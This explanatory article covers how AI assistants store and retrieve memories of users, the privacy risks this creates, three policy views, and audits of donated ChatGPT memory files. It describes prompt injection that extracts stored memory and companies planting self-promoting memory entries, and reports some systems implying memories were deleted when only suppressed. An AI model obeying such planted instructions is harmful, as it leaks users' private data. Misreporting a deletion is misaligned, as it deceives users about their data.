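# AI assistants' stored memory of their users as a target for extraction and misuse

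## How AI assistants remember their users

An AI assistant's memory is the information about a user that the assistant's application keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI all have one. It usually includes the user's job, tastes, family and current projects. Its purpose is to save users from repeating themselves, so someone who described their camera equipment in March can ask for a compatible flash in June. The software records most of this information without being asked.

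Together, the notes form a profile of the user that others can also use. A thief might want it for blackmail or impersonation, and lawyers and advertisers have their own reasons for wanting it. Extraction means obtaining stored information about a user without that user's agreement, either because the assistant discloses it directly or because someone infers it from the assistant's output. How hard this is depends largely on where the notes are stored and what causes them to be added to the model's context.

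### Three things called memory

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, hold what it learned from its training data, such as French grammar and the biographies of famous people. An ordinary chat does not change the weights, even when a user tells ChatGPT the name of her dog.

The context window is the text a model can read while producing a reply. It contains the user's latest message, earlier messages in the chat, the provider's standing instructions and anything else the application inserts. An assistant can refer back to the start of a long chat only because the application supplies the earlier messages again at every turn, and a new chat starts without them.

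An assistant's memory is stored outside the model, in a database or a set of files. The application writes records there and later copies some of them into the context window, where a fact from last year appears as text alongside the user's latest messages.

For a long time, chatbots mostly did not remember what users told them, though people often assumed they did. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled writing a post to correct this misconception, but acknowledged that an OpenAI update had since made it true for paying subscribers.

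Training is the one route from the memory store back to a model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. A user's remark can therefore end up in the training data of a later model. Recovering one person's remark from a model's weights is usually unreliable, whereas the memory store holds it as a readable sentence attached to the user's account.

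### How a note gets written

The oldest memory design in ChatGPT is the saved memory, a short note about the user that the model writes during a chat and that goes into a list the user can open. While composing a reply, the model saves a note by calling the memory tool, a function it invokes by producing a request in a fixed format. The request contains a sentence such as "User is vegetarian", which the application adds to the list. In later chats, the application inserts the listed notes into the context window, and the model takes them into account.

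The weak point is how the assistant decides what to save. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a reporter who once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. The request applied to one meal plan, but ChatGPT stored a lasting note that the reporter doesn't care for lentils. Such notes also go out of date. A record that someone is planning a party for next Saturday is wrong by Sunday, and the basic design has no step for correcting it.

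In background synthesis, the choice of what to remember is made between sessions, when a process reads past chats and rewrites the assistant's stored description of the user. The process can pick up a detail that nobody flagged at the time, combine remarks made months apart, and change "is going to" into "went" once a date has passed. Because the description is synthesized from many conversations, a sentence in it may match nothing the user said, and is harder to trace to a source or remove by deleting one chat.

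Until recently, Claude remembered users through a periodic summary and a search tool. In *The Memory Heist*, the student developer Ayush Paul (2026) described both as they stood in July 2026. A daily process condensed recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user, which the application added to every new conversation. The model could also search the full history of past chats whenever a question seemed to need it, which let it retrieve details that the summary had left out.

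Agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or file editor, often store memory in a much simpler form when people run them on their own computers. The developer Manton Reece (2026) noted that OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the self-hosted agent OpenClaw keep their memory in Markdown files, which are text files with light formatting, and that this makes the memory fairly transparent. The agent reads these notes into its context window when it needs them and edits them like any other document. The owner can open the files in a text editor, and any other program with permission to read the folder can open them too.

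### How stored records return to a chat

A store that grows for years will either not fit in the context window or leave too little room for anything else. The application then has to choose which records to insert, a step called retrieval, usually using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A vector store is a database that keeps each record with its embedding.

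Write E(x) for the embedding of a text x, q for the current text (say, the user's question), and m₁ to mₙ for the stored records. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

similarity(q, mᵢ) = E(q) · E(mᵢ) / ( ‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(mᵢ)‖ )

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the double bars stand for a list's length as an arrow in space. The result is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system computes this number for each record, or uses a shortcut that approximates the same ranking, and returns

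R(q) = the k records with the highest similarity(q, mᵢ)

for some fixed number k.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the rule works. Suppose a user asks what to eat before a long run, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The store holds three records: "is training for a marathon" at (0.6, 0.8), "does not like lentils" at (1, 0) and "programs mostly in Python" at (0.6, −0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the dot product, which is 0.96 for the marathon record, 0.80 for the lentil record and 0 for the Python record. With k = 2, the first two records go into the context window, and the model can suggest a meal without lentils. With k = 3, the Python record is also included, because the rule returns k records however poor the match, unless the designers add a cut-off.

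The formula ranks records by how close they are in meaning to q, without accounting for how sensitive a record is or whether the user would want it raised. Whoever supplies the text that becomes q therefore has some influence over which records are retrieved.

Johann Rehberger investigated the 2025 version of ChatGPT's memory in detail and found that it kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it at the start of every new chat. His findings persuaded Willison, who had first guessed that ChatGPT retrieved relevant old conversations for each question. An inserted summary exposes the same broad portrait of the user in every conversation, whether or not it is relevant. Retrieval adds only a few records at a time, but the store behind it can be far larger, and someone can query it repeatedly.

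### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI tested its memory feature in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and launched it that April. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at OpenAI, later described the first version to Axios as something like a personalised notebook. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of 4 June 2026, acknowledges that version's faults. The model wrote notes only during a conversation and needed strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Using it could feel like talking to someone who had jotted down a few things and forgotten the rest.

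On 10 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to the user's past chats as well as the saved list. This was OpenAI's first version of background synthesis, which it calls "dreaming". OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food, without asking ChatGPT to remember it, and later asks what to have for lunch.

Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of him, which had several sections, including dated observations about his interests and technical data about his account. A model's printout of its own context is weaker evidence than a company's documentation, but it fits what Rehberger had found, and Willison had already seen memory affect ChatGPT's responses. When he asked it to put his dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. He asked why, and ChatGPT replied,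 in part, that he had mentioned being there before. He also had to rerun an experiment testing whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because the model already had his location from earlier chats. In August 2025 OpenAI added an option he had asked for, which keeps memory within a single project (a group of related chats).

Until the June 2026 version, OpenAI wrote, dreaming had supplemented the saved list and had never been "sufficient as a standalone memory system". The new architecture can work without that list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that it replaces the bullet points with a prose profile, split into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users see a memory summary, which may leave out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

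OpenAI also cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users by a factor of about five. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* described this as the first time free accounts would build up memories through dreaming. That seems slightly inconsistent with Willison's note that the chat-history feature began reaching free users on 3 June 2025. OpenAI's statement that only now could it offer free users a version that met its quality bar probably explains the difference.

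The company published three tests of the change, comparing the 2024 saved memories, the 2025 combination and the 2026 system. In the recall test, the model succeeds if it correctly uses a fact about the user that the prompt requires, such as which camera they own. The Decoder reported success rates of 41.5 percent for 2024, 67.9 percent for 2025 and 82.8 percent for 2026. In a test of following preferences, such as offering vegetarian dishes to a vegetarian, the rate rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. The third test uses prompts whose right answer changes over time, and the rate rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026.

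OpenAI ran these tests itself, on prompts it created, and they support a fairly narrow claim that ChatGPT now brings up the right fact about twice as often as in 2024 when a prompt calls for one. ChatGPT still answered a quarter of the time-sensitive prompts incorrectly. As OpenAI describes them, the tests reward a model for using what it remembers and don't penalize it for volunteering a true but unwanted fact, except perhaps when the user had already asked it not to mention the subject.

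The range of material that ChatGPT's memory can draw on has widened since June. By late October, depending on plan and region, it included past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history. ChatGPT does not search that history for every reply, only when context seems likely to help. Users can still switch back to the old list where the option is available.

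### Claude, Gemini and Meta AI

Anthropic made memory available to all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to a guide from Syracuse University. Memory then used the summary-and-search design that Paul described. On 25 August the company replaced the summary with a new system, announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude now adds topics to memory during the chat, and each topic is a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Only a small number of Team and Enterprise organisations still have the old 24-hour summary.

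Within three months, OpenAI moved its users from a list of short notes to a synthesised profile, and Anthropic made the opposite change. Both companies gave keeping memory up to date as a reason. OpenAI's background process can revise a travel plan after the trip ends, while Anthropic's version records a moved deadline at once, so that it is available in the next conversation. The industry does not seem to have settled which design is better, and a user or a thief would find rather different information in each.

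Claude has kept its search tool. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, paying users can have Claude search their past chats using retrieval, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Inside a project, Claude can search only that project's chats, and Anthropic has tried to keep it from searching chats that used linked bank accounts. Memory is less restricted, since by default Claude can use a note from one project in chats outside any project.

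Google's Gemini and Meta AI also carry details from earlier chats into new ones. Both companies hold a great deal of other information about the same people from products such as Gmail and Instagram, which makes it harder to say where an assistant's memory ends.

### One remark, followed through

A hypothetical user, Dana, asks ChatGPT in April for a week of light dinners. She mentions that she started sertraline, an antidepressant, last month and that her stomach has been unsettled since. The model writes the meal plan and also calls its memory tool, which adds a line to its saved list: "Started sertraline in March; prefers light dinners."

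A few days later, the background process reads this chat along with several others, in which Dana asked about train times and had ChatGPT tidy up her CV. It writes a new summary, recording that Dana works in logistics, is applying for jobs, likes light evening meals and has taken sertraline since March. The summary no longer includes the recipes, and the name of the drug now appears next to her job search.

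In May, Dana opens a new chat and asks for help preparing for an interview. The application inserts the summary. The model lists likely questions, then recommends a small breakfast on the day because sertraline has been upsetting her stomach, although she has not mentioned medicine in this chat. That information is now in the April chat, the saved note and the summary, and deleting the chat would not necessarily remove the note.

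How an assistant saves and retrieves memories depends on its design. Between April 2025 and June 2026, ChatGPT used both the saved list and the background process, as in Dana's case; the newer version can write the summary from the chat without the intermediate note. In a vector store, a request for interview questions would probably be too different in meaning from a record about sertraline to retrieve it. A question about keeping calm before the interview would be much closer in meaning and might well retrieve it.

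The first step in this chain would fail on Claude because, by default, Anthropic keeps health and other sensitive topics out of memory unless the user switches them on. Dana's original chat would still be in her history, however, and on a paid plan the search tool could find it. OpenAI instead warns users on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

### When the assistant can also act

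Until recently, assistants could do little with a remembered fact except show it on the user's own screen. They can do more now that providers have connected them to mailboxes and shops. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 29 September the company launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computer, using whatever apps the user connects. About a month later, OpenAI opened iCloud mail and calendars to ChatGPT on all plans, and the next day some subscribers could text their dot by phone, with the same memory and connections.

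In November, OpenAI (2026) introduced Wallet, which lets a dot pay at an online checkout with a substitute payment credential, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card number. The profile has no such substitute, because its contents are useful only as readable text in the context window.

In August, Anthropic also gave ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, a single memory that they share when Cowork runs in the cloud. About a week earlier, Claude had gained the ability to send email through Gmail and manage files in Google Drive, as Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) noted. Some remembered details leave the conversation even without an agent. For example, ChatGPT may use a location or a dietary preference to word a web search.

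An assistant that reads outside material and can also send information out is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file, email or tool reply and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the user's request and the outside text arrive in the same context window, and models have no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from those in the outside text.

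Memory isolation means storing each user's memory so that no other user's queries can retrieve it. ChatGPT, for instance, keeps a separate memory for each account, even when two accounts are signed in on the same phone. Isolation does not protect against prompt injection, because a planted instruction runs inside the victim's session, where the application normally supplies the victim's memory.

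## Three views of what should be done about stored memory

If an assistant can recall a fact to help its user, an attacker who plants an instruction in that user's session may be able to extract it too. People disagree about the remedy. The companies that build assistants mostly defend a user-control view, which holds that memory benefits users and is acceptable if they can see it, edit it and switch it off. Privacy groups and some security researchers lean towards a store-less view, which holds that accumulating information is itself the danger, so an assistant should keep little of it, for a short time and for stated purposes. Others, notably at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington, worry more about where a remembered fact goes next. On their restricted-use view, rules should govern use more than storage. Many people hold parts of two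 of these views.

### The user-control view

The providers' first argument for memory is that it saves users from repeating themselves. OpenAI describes memory as letting conversations start "from shared context rather than from scratch". In Anthropic's example, a user plans a conference with Claude in chat and later asks Cowork for a budget, and Cowork already has the headcount, the city and the speakers. Google made a similar case in March 2025, when it offered to connect Gemini to people's Google apps, starting with Search. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* quotes the company's promise of responses that "directly address your needs".

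Memory can also make an answer more accurate. In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy in order to use TTL, a system that sets the brightness of a flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a shopping checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it has a record of the user's camera, waterproof housing and two flash units, so it recommends a particular trigger for one flash and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both. Even a very capable model could not give the right answer without these facts about the user. But OpenAI chose the example, and the photographer could have typed out the equipment list again.

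Some of the most useful facts are also sensitive. Anthropic mentions a gluten allergy, which Claude would need to know about when planning a week of meals. The company lets users switch such topics on because "what some consider sensitive, others may consider useful". This is probably the best argument for user control, because if people differ about what is sensitive, any single rule will be wrong for many of them, and each user can judge this better than a regulator or an engineer.

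The view has supporters outside the companies. In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Daniel Castro (2026) argues that policymakers should ensure that personalisation strengthens transparency, accountability and user control, rather than constrain its development.

The memory controls are fairly extensive. ChatGPT users can correct the memory summary, ask the assistant not to mention something, or delete what the summary shows and turn memory off. A "Sources" list under a reply may identify the old chat, file or email that contributed to it. A temporary chat adds nothing to memory, and the user can decide at the start whether it can use existing memories. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps the notes but stops Claude from using them, or reset it, which deletes them all. Claude's incognito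 chats stay out of both memory and the chat history.

A readable memory also gives users a chance to catch entries that outsiders have put there. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Microsoft's security researchers had found 31 companies trying to plant such entries. The companies had embedded prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling the assistant to remember them as trusted sources or to recommend their products first. A user who opens the list might notice a line praising a firm they have never heard of. (An assistant with no lasting memory would have nothing to plant it in.)

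OpenAI and Anthropic also make promises about sensitive data. OpenAI states on a help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, that it has trained ChatGPT "not to proactively remember sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. If the training always worked, ChatGPT would not have written the note about Dana's sertraline. On its main memory page, OpenAI is more cautious and warns that such details can appear in memory.

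Anthropic's promise is more specific. By default, Claude does not save information on topics including health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. If a user switches these topics on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something about one of them. Anthropic also says Claude never saves certain information, even on request, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

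OpenAI describes a trained tendency, which can fail on any particular remark, while Anthropic describes a setting, which works only if software recognises that a remark is sensitive. People rarely label what they write. "I need lighter dinners since I started the new tablets" is about health but names no illness or drug. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a CDT brief by Sampson and Bogen (2025), explains that a developer can easily define which fields a program may use when data is clearly labelled, but with free text must build something that detects the health condition before any rule can apply to it.

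Promises of control also have a mixed record. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* describes Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. It took snapshots of the screen every few seconds so that people could search for what they had seen. Microsoft told users that they were "always in control" and could pause the feature, filter out particular apps and delete snapshots. One security analysis then found that messages stayed in Recall's database after people had deleted them from their email or messaging apps. After an outcry, Microsoft made the feature opt-in and encrypted the snapshots. Defenders of user control could fairly reply that the pressure worked, since the second version had better controls. But outside experts found the flaws by examining the database, which an ordinary user with a settings page would not have done.

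### The store-less view

Someone who broke into Dana's account in May could read her April chat about dinners, but would first have to find it among chats about train times and drafts of her CV. They would learn within a few lines of the summary that she takes sertraline and is looking for a job.

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella argues that someone who wanted a quick read on a person's life would want their ChatGPT memory file rather than every chat. He had studied memory files from users who donated their data for research. He describes a chat history as messy and sprawling, full of code snippets, recipes and half-finished questions, while the memory file is much smaller and contains what the system selected to keep.

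Storing only selected facts saves an intruder a lot of reading, but the larger danger may come from combining those facts. Garimella imagines notes recording that a user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is pregnant with their second child. He thinks these facts, though unremarkable individually, would probably be enough together to find the person in two LinkedIn searches. Privacy International notes that while Spotify might know someone is listening to a playlist called "depressing songs", an assistant could compare this with the person's latest text messages and infer how they feel and why. A post on the OECD's AI site describes the result as a "digital portrait richer than any search history".

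A short profile is also easier to steal. An attacker who relies on an injected instruction may have only a narrow way to get data out, such as one email or web request, which can hold a few paragraphs but not years of conversation. If the application inserts a summary into every new chat, as ChatGPT did in 2025, the profile is already in the context window when the malicious instruction arrives.

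Security researchers have been struck by how readable these profiles are. Willison asked whether any earlier consumer product had been so good at building a human-readable profile of its users. Credit agencies, Facebook and Google might know more about him, he wrote, but he doubted that they had ever released a feature that could synthesise the data this way. Bruce Schneier, in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, quoted him at length, agreed, and predicted "a whole new world of intimate surveillance". Schneier's post is a warning and does not call for assistants to store less.

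The argument about compression is weaker when the chats themselves are available. Anyone who takes over an account, or obtains its contents through a court, will often get the chats too and can have a language model summarise them. Garimella's own study suggests that this would be cheap. He had GPT-5 label 12,112 memories on nine privacy and content questions, which took a few hours and cost less than ten dollars in model fees. Summarising one person's chats would presumably not cost much more. A court might prefer the original chats anyway, since a summary can misstate what the user wrote. The summary therefore adds most to the danger when an intruder can reach the context window but not the stored chats.

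Another argument for storing less is that a user who lets an assistant remember something for meal planning cannot foresee what the company will want to do with it in five years. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Meta, Google and OpenAI are all exploring ways to advertise on their chatbots. Miranda Bogen, CDT's chief technologist, told Axios that without robust protections "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist". Garimella points out that a memory file already contains much of the information used in an advertising profile. It may record that someone is managing debt, trying to get pregnant or trying to stop drinking, and such facts could affect which products an assistant suggests and when.

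In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, Ben Werdmuller (2026) writes that all the major vendors provide services that the military and law enforcement use, and asks what would happen if one of those government agencies wanted the profiles. He concludes that the companies "simply cannot be trusted" with such intimate material and should not hold it. He also suspects that chatbots are profiling the people their users talk about. This is a serious problem for the user-control view, because a friend or former partner whom a user describes to ChatGPT has no settings page for correcting the description.

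The third view is that users should limit what companies store about them. In *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide last reviewed in August 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, suggests using chatbots without an account where possible and sharing as little personal information as possible, because anything a company stores is open to data breaches and government requests. This includes "temporary" chats, which, when EFF checked, Google kept for 72 hours in Gemini, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept for 30 days.

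Keeping data only briefly does not fully solve the problem. Mireshghallah and Li, in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, describe a federal court order of May 2025 that required OpenAI to preserve consumer chats even after users had deleted them. Such an order overrides both the company's retention limits and users' deletions. The only data it cannot reach is data the company never received, so a strict version of the view that companies should store less leads towards keeping memory on the user's device. Privacy International wants assistants to process data on the device as much as possible.

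Local storage has its own risks, however. Recall kept its snapshots on the user's computer, but Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, called it "a dangerous honeypot for hackers", as Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024) reported. More recently, she has focused on what agents can access. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* covers her response to a prediction that Microsoft's Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by following their family group chats. She listed what Copilot would need to access, including her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal messages. An assistant with that access could expose a great deal even if it kept no memory from one day to the next.

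These writers mostly don't say how little stored memory would be enough. Privacy International asks for "minimal and momentary access" to data and systems, with defaults that follow data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. It also asks for fine-grained user controls. It accepts that assistants become more useful as they get more data, but does not say how much of that usefulness people should give up.

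### The restricted-use view

When ChatGPT brought up Dana's medication while helping her prepare for an interview, the problem was mainly that the fact appeared in the wrong setting. She had chosen to mention the drug, and remembering it would have been useful for next week's dinners. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, built a general theory of privacy around cases like this, called contextual integrity. She introduced it in 2004 and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). According to the theory, privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from.

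Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. The condition might be that the recipient keeps the information confidential, or that the subject has agreed to the transfer. Suppose Dana tells her doctor about a side effect of the drug, and the doctor then tells Dana's employer.

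| Parameter | Dana tells her doctor | The doctor tells Dana's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Dana | The doctor |
| Recipient | The doctor | The employer |
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Type of information | Her medication | Her medication |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence, for treatment | Without her agreement |

Both columns have the same subject and type of information, but the norms of medicine permit Dana's disclosure and forbid the doctor's. A referral letter to a specialist would also have a new sender and recipient, but would normally be fine because patients expect doctors to share what treatment requires. The theory therefore does not equate privacy with secrecy. It also does not equate privacy with individual control, since the norms bind the doctor whether or not Dana has filled in a form.

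This scheme fits assistants awkwardly because a single application takes on many roles. Bogen's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* describes people who use one tool to draft work emails, interpret blood test results and get advice on budgeting. She asks what would stop the tool from using all of this information when someone asks which career might suit them, or when their agent negotiates with a life insurance company. People had often worked hard to keep these parts of their lives separate.

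Memory makes the problem worse by discarding most of the parameters. The note "Started sertraline in March" keeps the subject and the type of information but loses the condition, which is that Dana mentioned the drug so that ChatGPT could plan her dinners.

Under the theory, a surprising recollection is not always a breach. In the interview chat, the fact went back to Dana herself, and some people would welcome the tip about breakfast. But suppose her dot had emailed the recruiter to ask for a later slot because of her medication. Almost everyone would see a breach, because the recipient would be a possible employer. Assistants that can send messages and fill in forms therefore have many more ways to break a norm than a chatbot that only shows text to its user.

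Sampson and Bogen conclude that assistants need "controls that support specific purpose limitations". In their example, someone tells a chatbot about a health condition to ask about symptoms, treatments and risk factors, but may not want the system to use the information for targeted advertising or in answers unrelated to the condition. An on/off switch cannot express this preference, because the user wants the chatbot to remember the condition but limit how it uses the information.

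In their brief, they also explain why they would not leave the whole job to users. People have dozens or hundreds of digital services and lack the time and understanding to make informed choices about each one. Some harms would also remain after perfect disclosure, because a company can infer a person's circumstances and exploit them even if nobody explicitly collected or disclosed those details.

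Developers could restrict use at several points. The simplest method is to let the model read everything and instruct it to be discreet. A firmer one is to keep unsuitable records out of the context window. Suppose that each stored record mᵢ carries a set of permitted purposes, P(mᵢ), and that the application gives the current conversation a purpose p. The retrieval rule then becomes

R(q, p) = the k records with the highest similarity(q, mᵢ), among those for which p is in P(mᵢ)

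If the sertraline note may be used only for "meals" and "health", the system will not retrieve it for a question about keeping calm before an interview when the purpose is "job search", however close the two texts are in meaning. An injected instruction in that chat could not make the model reveal the note either, because the model would never have received it. But this protection depends on how the system sets the purpose p. If the model infers p from the conversation, an attacker who can add text to the conversation might be able to change it.

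Some products already separate memories coarsely. OpenAI, for example, offers an option to keep memory within a single project. But users have to sort their conversations into projects in advance, and a medical remark made in a work project remains available throughout that project. Schneier and others have proposed a more thorough separation, in which people's personal data stores are independent of the AI systems that use them. Such a store would have to disclose data selectively and keep the rest secret. Schneier argues that building AI and keeping data confidential and intact require different engineering skills, so separating them could let each improve without waiting for the other.

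Deciding which purposes each fact may be used for may be harder than enforcing the decision. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the think tank New America, describes a user who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later, while the user is applying for disability accommodations, the agent draws on that request to recommend insurance coverage. Some users would be grateful, while others would be alarmed that the agent had connected the two. New America considers it nearly impossible to define purposes in advance for agents whose job is to recombine data as a task requires. It also notes that systems built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to other software, tend to offer either sweeping access or none, so users can rarely grant permission for just one purpose.

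Even perfect labels would not protect stored memory from a thief who copied the whole database or a court that ordered the company to produce it. Supporters of storing less would say these are the cases to plan for.

### The facts that divide them

The three views lead to different treatments of Dana's note. Under the user-control view, ChatGPT could save it as long as she could find and delete it. A designer who wanted to store less might keep "prefers light dinners" until the meal plan ended and never record the drug. Under restricted use, ChatGPT could keep the note for years and use it for meals and medical questions, but not for job applications or advertising. Which view is most sensible depends partly on values, such as how much inconvenience privacy is worth, but much of the dispute is about facts.

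What should be done depends partly on what assistants store in practice. If memory files held little beyond coding preferences and favourite hotels, a settings page would probably be enough protection. The case for storing less is stronger if the files contain diagnoses, passwords, details about other people, or guesses about a user's personality. Audits of exported memory files can show much of what is stored and test whether companies keep their promises about sensitive topics.

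The restricted-use view depends heavily on whether models can keep a remembered fact in the setting where it belongs. If models can read a sensitive note and reliably leave it out of an unrelated email, developers can restrict use without rebuilding the memory store. If models often fail at this, which researchers can measure with benchmarks, developers will have to use separate stores or not keep the note at all.

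Which protections work also depends on who can take the information and how. Purpose labels could help against an injected instruction that reaches only the current context window, but not against a stolen password. Deleting the summary would not help much against a stolen password either if the thief could still open the old chats. The main protection against a subpoena is for the company not to have the data. An advertiser may never need to take anything, because the company that holds the profile can use it on the advertiser's behalf.

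The user-control view fails if the controls do not do what users think they do. Bogen reports that in her team's tests, some systems' responses suggested that they had removed a memory, but further questioning revealed that they were only suppressing it. One reader tried to reproduce this result with ChatGPT and could not. Even a delete button that always worked would protect only the people who opened the settings and recognised what to remove.

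A difficult question for the store-less view is how much less useful assistants would be if they forgot more. OpenAI's tests show that its 2026 memory recalls more than its 2024 memory did, but they do not measure how much worse ChatGPT would perform if it discarded each fact after a month, or kept only what users had asked it to keep. If the loss were small, it would be hard to justify holding years of personal detail for convenience, but if it were large, people would have to give up a lot of help to be safer, and many might refuse.

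## What assistants record and infer about people

Outsiders cannot inspect a provider's memory store, so most of what they know about its contents comes from data donation. ChatGPT lets users download their data, and researchers recruit volunteers to share theirs. Until some point this year, the download included each note ChatGPT had saved and the message just before it.

Two audits have examined real memory files donated by ChatGPT users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) covers 80 regular users, about a third of them American and most of the rest European. Of these, 65 had memories, 2,050 in total. Garimella drew on more than 1,200 donors from countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 12,112 memories belonging to 766 people. Both audits cover the saved notes that ChatGPT wrote during chats, not the prose profile that OpenAI introduced in June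 2026. Donors had to be willing to show strangers their chats, so the people with the most to hide are probably missing.

### Who decides what goes in

ChatGPT wrote about 96 percent of the notes in the smaller audit without being asked. Dash and colleagues calculated this by searching the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save", "store" and "forget", which they found in only 84 cases. This method would miss requests such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and would wrongly count "I can't remember what this function does" as a request.

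Garimella's figure for requested notes is even lower, at 0.6 percent, based on having GPT-5 look for signs that the user had asked for the note. The difference seems to come mostly from the method rather than the people. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) ran a keyword search on apparently the same donors, since they also count 766 people with memories. They added Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases, allowed for misspellings, and got 4.6 percent, close to the result for the Americans and Europeans.

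On any of these counts, ChatGPT saved at least 95 percent of the notes without being asked. The audits did not measure whether people liked the results, and some may have. Someone who keeps telling ChatGPT to be brief, for example, may be glad when it records that preference.

### What the notes contain

About 65 percent of the notes in Garimella's sample contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as that someone is building a web app or learning Mandarin. Names appear in 14.6 percent, jobs and other economic details in 5.8 percent, locations in 4.2 percent and family details in 3.7 percent. Only 29 notes give a location as precise as a postcode or address.

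Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o classify their notes using definitions from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Personal data is information about an identifiable person. Special-category data, which the law protects more strictly, covers health, religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters. GPT-4o labeled 28 percent of the notes as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing special-category data, most of it about health.

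These percentages are higher when counted by person. Of the 65 people with memories, 91 percent had at least one note with personal data and 54 percent had at least one with special-category data. Each person's file held about 32 notes on average, so even a small share of sensitive notes affects many people. The typical file in this sample therefore contained something sensitive, though the typical note could fairly be called harmless.

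The labels are not very reliable, however. Two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand and agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, but the model agreed with them only 74 percent of the time. The true share of a category as rare as 7 percent could therefore be a good deal higher or lower. The 28 percent figure also reflects a narrower definition of personal data than the law's. GPT-4o seems to have picked out the notes whose wording looked personal, whereas under the law even "prefers short answers" is arguably personal data once it is stored in a named person's account.

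Even so, some of the notes are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. When one woman described her symptoms and asked whether she might have diabetes, ChatGPT saved her age, weight category, symptoms and blood-sugar test result.

Garimella classed 84 notes, from 46 people, as highly sensitive. They make up 0.7 percent of his total, a tenth of the special-category share in the other audit, but his category is narrower. It includes mental-health crises, addiction, domestic violence and financial distress, and excludes ordinary mentions of health or politics.

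Some of the notes are highly sensitive. One names six drugs, nearly all with the dose, and another records that a user is behind on the mortgage and may lose the house. Two of the 12,112 notes contain working credentials: a student's database username and password, copied from homework, and an access token for an analytics account. In both cases, the user had typed the secret to get help with a technical problem, and ChatGPT saved it. Such notes are rare, but a single one can be enough for a thief to get into an account.

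GPT-5 did all of this labelling alone. Garimella spot-checked some of its labels and warned that the results may not be fully correct, but he did not measure how often GPT-5 agreed with human labellers. The credentials and drug lists are reliable because anyone reading the notes can recognise them, but the percentages are less certain.

Zaman and Hoque looked only at health. They report health disclosures in 41 percent of memory entries, but 62 percent of those disclosures are "socio-demographic proxies", meaning a person's age, gender or job. The model they used, Llama 3.3, rated 82 percent of all entries as posing no health-privacy risk.

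They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic details. Their own figures do not really support this, since 3.6 percent of both memory entries and original conversations fell into the top two risk levels. Symptoms made up 16 percent of health disclosures in conversations and 4 percent of those in memory.

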